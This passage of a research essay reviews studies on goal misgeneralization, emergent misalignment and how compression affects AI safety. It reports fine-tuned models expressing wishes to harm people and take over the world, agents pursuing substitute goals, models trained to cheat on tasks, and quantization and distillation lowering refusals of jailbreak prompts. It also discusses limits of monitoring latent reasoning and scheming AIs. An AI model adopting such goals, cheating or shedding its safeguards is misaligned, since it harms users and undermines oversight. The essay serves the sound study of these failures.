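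Written reasoning was most useful when it contradicted the answer. When the hint had changed the answer to a math problem, the new answer conflicted with the model's last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Written reasoning on general questions rarely contained such an obvious contradiction, because a model can find plausible support for almost any option. Translating the continuous states into words helped on math, where the translations often contained numbers from the calculation. On general questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same uninformative phrase about "People" every time.

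These models are tiny compared with Astra, and the researchers had trained them to rely on hints. They didn't test looped transformers. The continuous states may also have contributed little to the models' answers on general questions, since earlier studies found that removing them doesn't reduce accuracy on such questions.

Looped models might be easier to interpret in one respect. Geiping's model was trained with varying numbers of rounds, so its coda can turn the state after any round into a prediction. A developer could therefore record how the likely next token changes from round to round, though this wouldn't necessarily show why it changes. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) has begun to track how the internal states of eight such models develop over the rounds.

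A probe also detects only what its makers chose to look for, while someone who reads a chain of thought may notice a plan that nobody was looking for. This affects how to count opaque serial depth, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which parts of a computation are interpretable. If people could read continuous states as well as they read words, the depth of the last design in the table would drop from 4.9 million steps to 4,920. To judge whether a state is interpretable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone who sees only that state can answer questions about the model's reasoning. So far, Ferreira and colleagues have shown this for one question, about hints, and mainly in math.

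## Whether efficiency changes goals as well as methods

Limits on steps, neurons or tokens can change how a model does its task. To find out whether they also change its goals, researchers would have to train models under different limits, select those that perform equally well in training, and test them in new situations where different goals lead to different behavior.

The maze with red doors would make a good test. Suppose researchers train 50 agents with no penalty on the size of their weights and 50 with a strong penalty, and all 100 learn to reach the doors equally well. The agents then enter a maze with blue doors and a few red objects. If 10 agents from the first group and 40 from the second go to the red objects, the penalty has changed what agents aim for. Agents that keep running into walls wouldn't count, because they can no longer navigate and their behavior doesn't show what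 they are aiming for.

No such experiment has turned up in the published literature, so the evidence is indirect.

### Simple cues that beat better ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied what networks learn when several cues predict the right answer but one is simpler. In one dataset, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. Shuffling the vehicles had no effect on their answers, even though a network trained only on the vehicles was right 95.4% of the time.

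In another dataset, the networks relied on the simple cue even though it was right only 95% of the time and each of the complicated cues was always right. They got about 95% of new examples right, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple cue. They got at least 98% of the training examples right, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions to the simple cue instead of learning a complicated one. Without the simple cue, the same kinds of network learned the complicated cues perfectly.

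This study also comes closest to varying the strength of an efficiency pressure. Shah and colleagues searched over several values of weight decay and other training settings, and the best networks still relied only on the simple cue. The preference for that cue therefore seems to come mostly from gradient descent. But these networks only classify examples, and relying on a cue is different from having a goal.

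A preference for simple cues can also protect a network from bad ones. Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression, in which a network picks the cue with the smallest total of

bits to describe the cue + N × extra bits per example

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits measure how badly the cue predicts the answers. In their experiments, networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. They could go by its shape, as intended, or by its color or a watermark, both of which depended on where the image came from. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the cues compare like this:

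| Cue | Bits to describe | Extra bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 100 | 0.3 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Watermark | 10,000 | 0.05 |

With 6,000 examples, shape has the lowest total, at 1,600 bits. If every bit of description counted double, color would have the lowest total, at 2,000 against 2,600 for the next lowest. With 200,000 examples, the watermark has the lowest total, at 20,000 against 21,000, but doubling the weight on description makes shape the lowest. The same change therefore favors an unintended cue with the smaller dataset and the intended cue with the larger one. Real networks changed cues in the way this theory predicts, but Marty and colleagues varied the data and the cues, not the weight on description.

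### Agents that run past the coin

Playing a game can require a goal, unlike sorting images. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent discussed in the debate about counting goals. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran right to the end of the level instead of collecting it, but still avoided enemies and obstacles on the way.

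In training, the coin had always been next to a wall, so the researchers also made the wall passable to see whether the agent was heading for it. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the model that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so the model had learned two different substitutes for the intended goal.

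Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute is simpler or provides more frequent feedback. More frequent feedback may explain the behavior of another of their agents, which earned rewards only for opening chests with keys. It trained where keys were scarce, but when keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, even those it did not need.

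In a third game, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which fits Hubinger's guess that color takes less computation to detect than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than color. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, and the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Which goal takes less computation therefore depends on the network and the images, so it is hard to guess from a description of the goal in words.

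None of these experiments varied the pressure to save resources, but changing the training levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. An agent may not need rewards in the new levels, since *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that learned the right goal by continuing to train on them without any.

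A small bias matters most when the data barely distinguish two goals. Suppose running right fails in only one of 10,000 levels. An agent that ignores coins then loses just 0.01% of its average reward, and a slight preference for the simpler goal could outweigh that loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimizing the largest regret rather than maximizing average reward. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, so the failure counts in full even though it is rare. The paper proves that an agent can still have the wrong goal when it approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In its experiments, current methods based on regret were more reliable than ordinary training but didn't always find the ideal solution.

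### Bad medical advice and broad misalignment

The clearest link between efficiency and values comes from language models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples of insecure code. Its answers to unrelated questions then included wishes to harm people and take over the world, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course.

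A model trained to write insecure code changes in other ways too, even though it could learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, using 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. They first tried mixing in good advice on other topics, but the model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When they diluted the bad advice further, to 1:12, the model was no longer broadly misaligned, but it also mostly stopped giving bad medical advice.

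They succeeded by minimizing

loss on the bad medical advice + λ × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities on other topics have moved from those of the original model. Here λ is a price on changing behavior outside medicine, not on using a resource. Training with this term produced a narrow solution, and training without it produced a general one.

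In both cases, the original weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted only a small addition to one of the model's 48 layers. The simplest version was a single list of numbers added to the layer's internal state. The others were adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. To measure efficiency, the researchers multiplied each finished addition by a range of factors, which changes its norm but not its direction, and recorded the loss on the medical examples at each size. To measure stability, they mixed the addition, x, with random noise, y, at right angles to it:

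x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

At ε = 0.6, for example, x keeps 80% of its size.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Norm at which the loss is lowest | Usually smaller | Usually larger |
| Lowest loss on the medical examples | Lower | Higher |
| Effect of noise on the loss | Rises more slowly | Rises faster |

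When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrowly misaligned model became broadly misaligned. With a weak KL penalty, some models seemed narrowly misaligned until the researchers scaled up the addition, which revealed general misalignment.

These results connect efficiency to values because the two solutions differ in how widely a model behaves badly, and the general solution needs a smaller norm. The norm is the quantity that weight decay penalizes and that helps explain grokking. Any penalty on it would favor the general solution. But the researchers didn't vary such a penalty, and the general solution also has a lower training loss, so training would favor it even without a penalty.

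### Why the general solution has a lower loss

One of the researchers suggested in the comments why a model would get better at giving bad medical advice by becoming bad in general. A model that is bad only on medical questions has to recognize them, and even a few misses can greatly increase its loss. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on 95% of questions but only 0.01 on the 5% that it fails to recognize as medical. Its average probability is also about 0.9, but its average loss is 0.28.

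A commenter doubted that capable models would make this mistake. Another replied that slight uncertainty is enough, though this is still a hypothesis. For example, a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, so a narrow model has to hedge, while a general model can give bad advice either way. A third commenter found the difference in loss unsurprising, because adding any extra term to training tends to raise the loss on the original examples. The narrow model's return to general misalignment partly answers this objection, but it doesn't show whether the norm or the loss caused the return.

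In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note that Soligo and colleagues (2026) also found the general solution easier to learn, using measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang's team looked for alternatives by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model with a similar or lower training loss.

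Broad misalignment is not inevitable, though. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became significantly misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average before it appeared. Stopping training early was less effective for models trained on medical advice, where it avoided misalignment in 67% of cases.

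This timing counts against a simple explanation based on efficiency. If gradient descent reached the solution with the smallest norm first, the misalignment should have appeared as the models learned the task. Weight decay probably did not cause the later change, because at 0.1% per update it would have shrunk the weights by only about 4% over the roughly 40 updates of fine-tuning. The models may instead have removed their remaining training loss by becoming more generally misaligned. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell.

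### What compression does to a finished model

Developers also save resources by compressing a finished model, either by pruning it (removing some of its weights) or by quantizing it (storing its weights at lower precision). Unlike training that penalizes resource use, simple pruning or rounding doesn't select between goals that earn the same reward, but it can damage the model's safety training.

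*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, although the quality of its answers held steady or improved.

Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, rounded each weight in three small chat models to one of 16 values. This reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with new jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, from 45.0% to 34.8%. The model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. But when Qwen2.5-3B's reply already began with eight tokens of compliance, quantization increased how often it continued into harmful content, from 18.0% to 24.2%.

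Kaya then changed the weights by the same amount in other ways. Shuffled or random errors had almost no effect on behavior on average, but reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the shift in behavior. The shifts therefore depended on the particular rounding errors rather than on low precision itself. If using fewer bits generally favored one kind of goal, the shifts should at least have been in the same direction.

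Models also differ in how much compression they can tolerate. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reduced the precision of the memory that holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. The precision at which safety began to collapse ranged from 6 bits to 2 bits across 11 models, and perplexity did not predict the collapse.

Pruning can make a model more or less safe, depending on which parameters it removes. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters can compromise its safety. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) also removes about 3%, but it targets parameters linked to unsafe output and makes that output less common.

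Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports a systematic loss of safety when developers use simple distillation to improve reasoning. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that three students became less safe on most tests after distillation on harmless instructions. The students stayed the same size, so a lack of capacity can't explain the change.

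The effects of distillation depend heavily on the method. *aiXamine* (2026) compares two distilled versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one that resisted attacks better than the original and one that did much worse. A single method can also have mixed effects. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models produced stereotypes in 10.5% of responses to ordinary prompts, up from 4.9%, but leaked private information less often.

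Most of these studies measure refusals or other specific behaviors, and a model can stop refusing without gaining a new goal. The curt refusals under a length penalty likewise may or may not have reflected a change in goals.

### What is already cheap to represent

The results on bad advice suggest that training favors whatever a model can already represent efficiently, good or bad. A language model's training data includes many villains, but few people who give terrible medical advice and are otherwise kind. Learning to "be a bad character" may therefore take a smaller change to the network than learning to "give bad advice, but only about medicine". One commenter on the work by Soligo and colleagues suggested that the same effect makes it easy to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

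This reading could become circular if "easy to learn" just meant "whatever the model learned". Some evidence avoids that problem because it comes from measurements of the model before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the original model's internal state that four unrelated kinds of bad training data have in common. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Zhang and colleagues also used the model's activity before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions.

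Earlier training can change which behaviors are easiest to learn. In Brown and Young's mazes, an agent's first goal still influenced it after training on a second, and when the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about what was new in the second. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models. The researchers first trained a model to respond under a special prompt much as it did by default, then taught it to cheat on tasks under that prompt. The cheating spread much further beyond the prompt than it did without the first step. For one prompt, a measure of how well the cheating stayed confined to its original context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

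The general solution's advantage may also be small. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discouraged fine-tuning from strengthening a few internal features and reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, with no loss of performance on the intended task. But the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

This is also relevant to the theoretical argument that schemers can have simpler goals. "Maximize hydrogen" may be a short goal, but a model trained on human writing may not have already learned a character that pursues it.

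The missing experiment looks feasible. *Scheming AIs* notes that it seems fairly straightforward to put models under more time pressure or limit their access to compute. Researchers could also fine-tune many copies of a model on bad medical advice, vary the strength of weight decay, and compare copies that reach the same loss on the medical examples. If the weight norm itself matters, stronger weight decay should make more of the copies misaligned on other topics. If the strength of weight decay makes no difference, the general solution's lower loss would better explain why models learn it.
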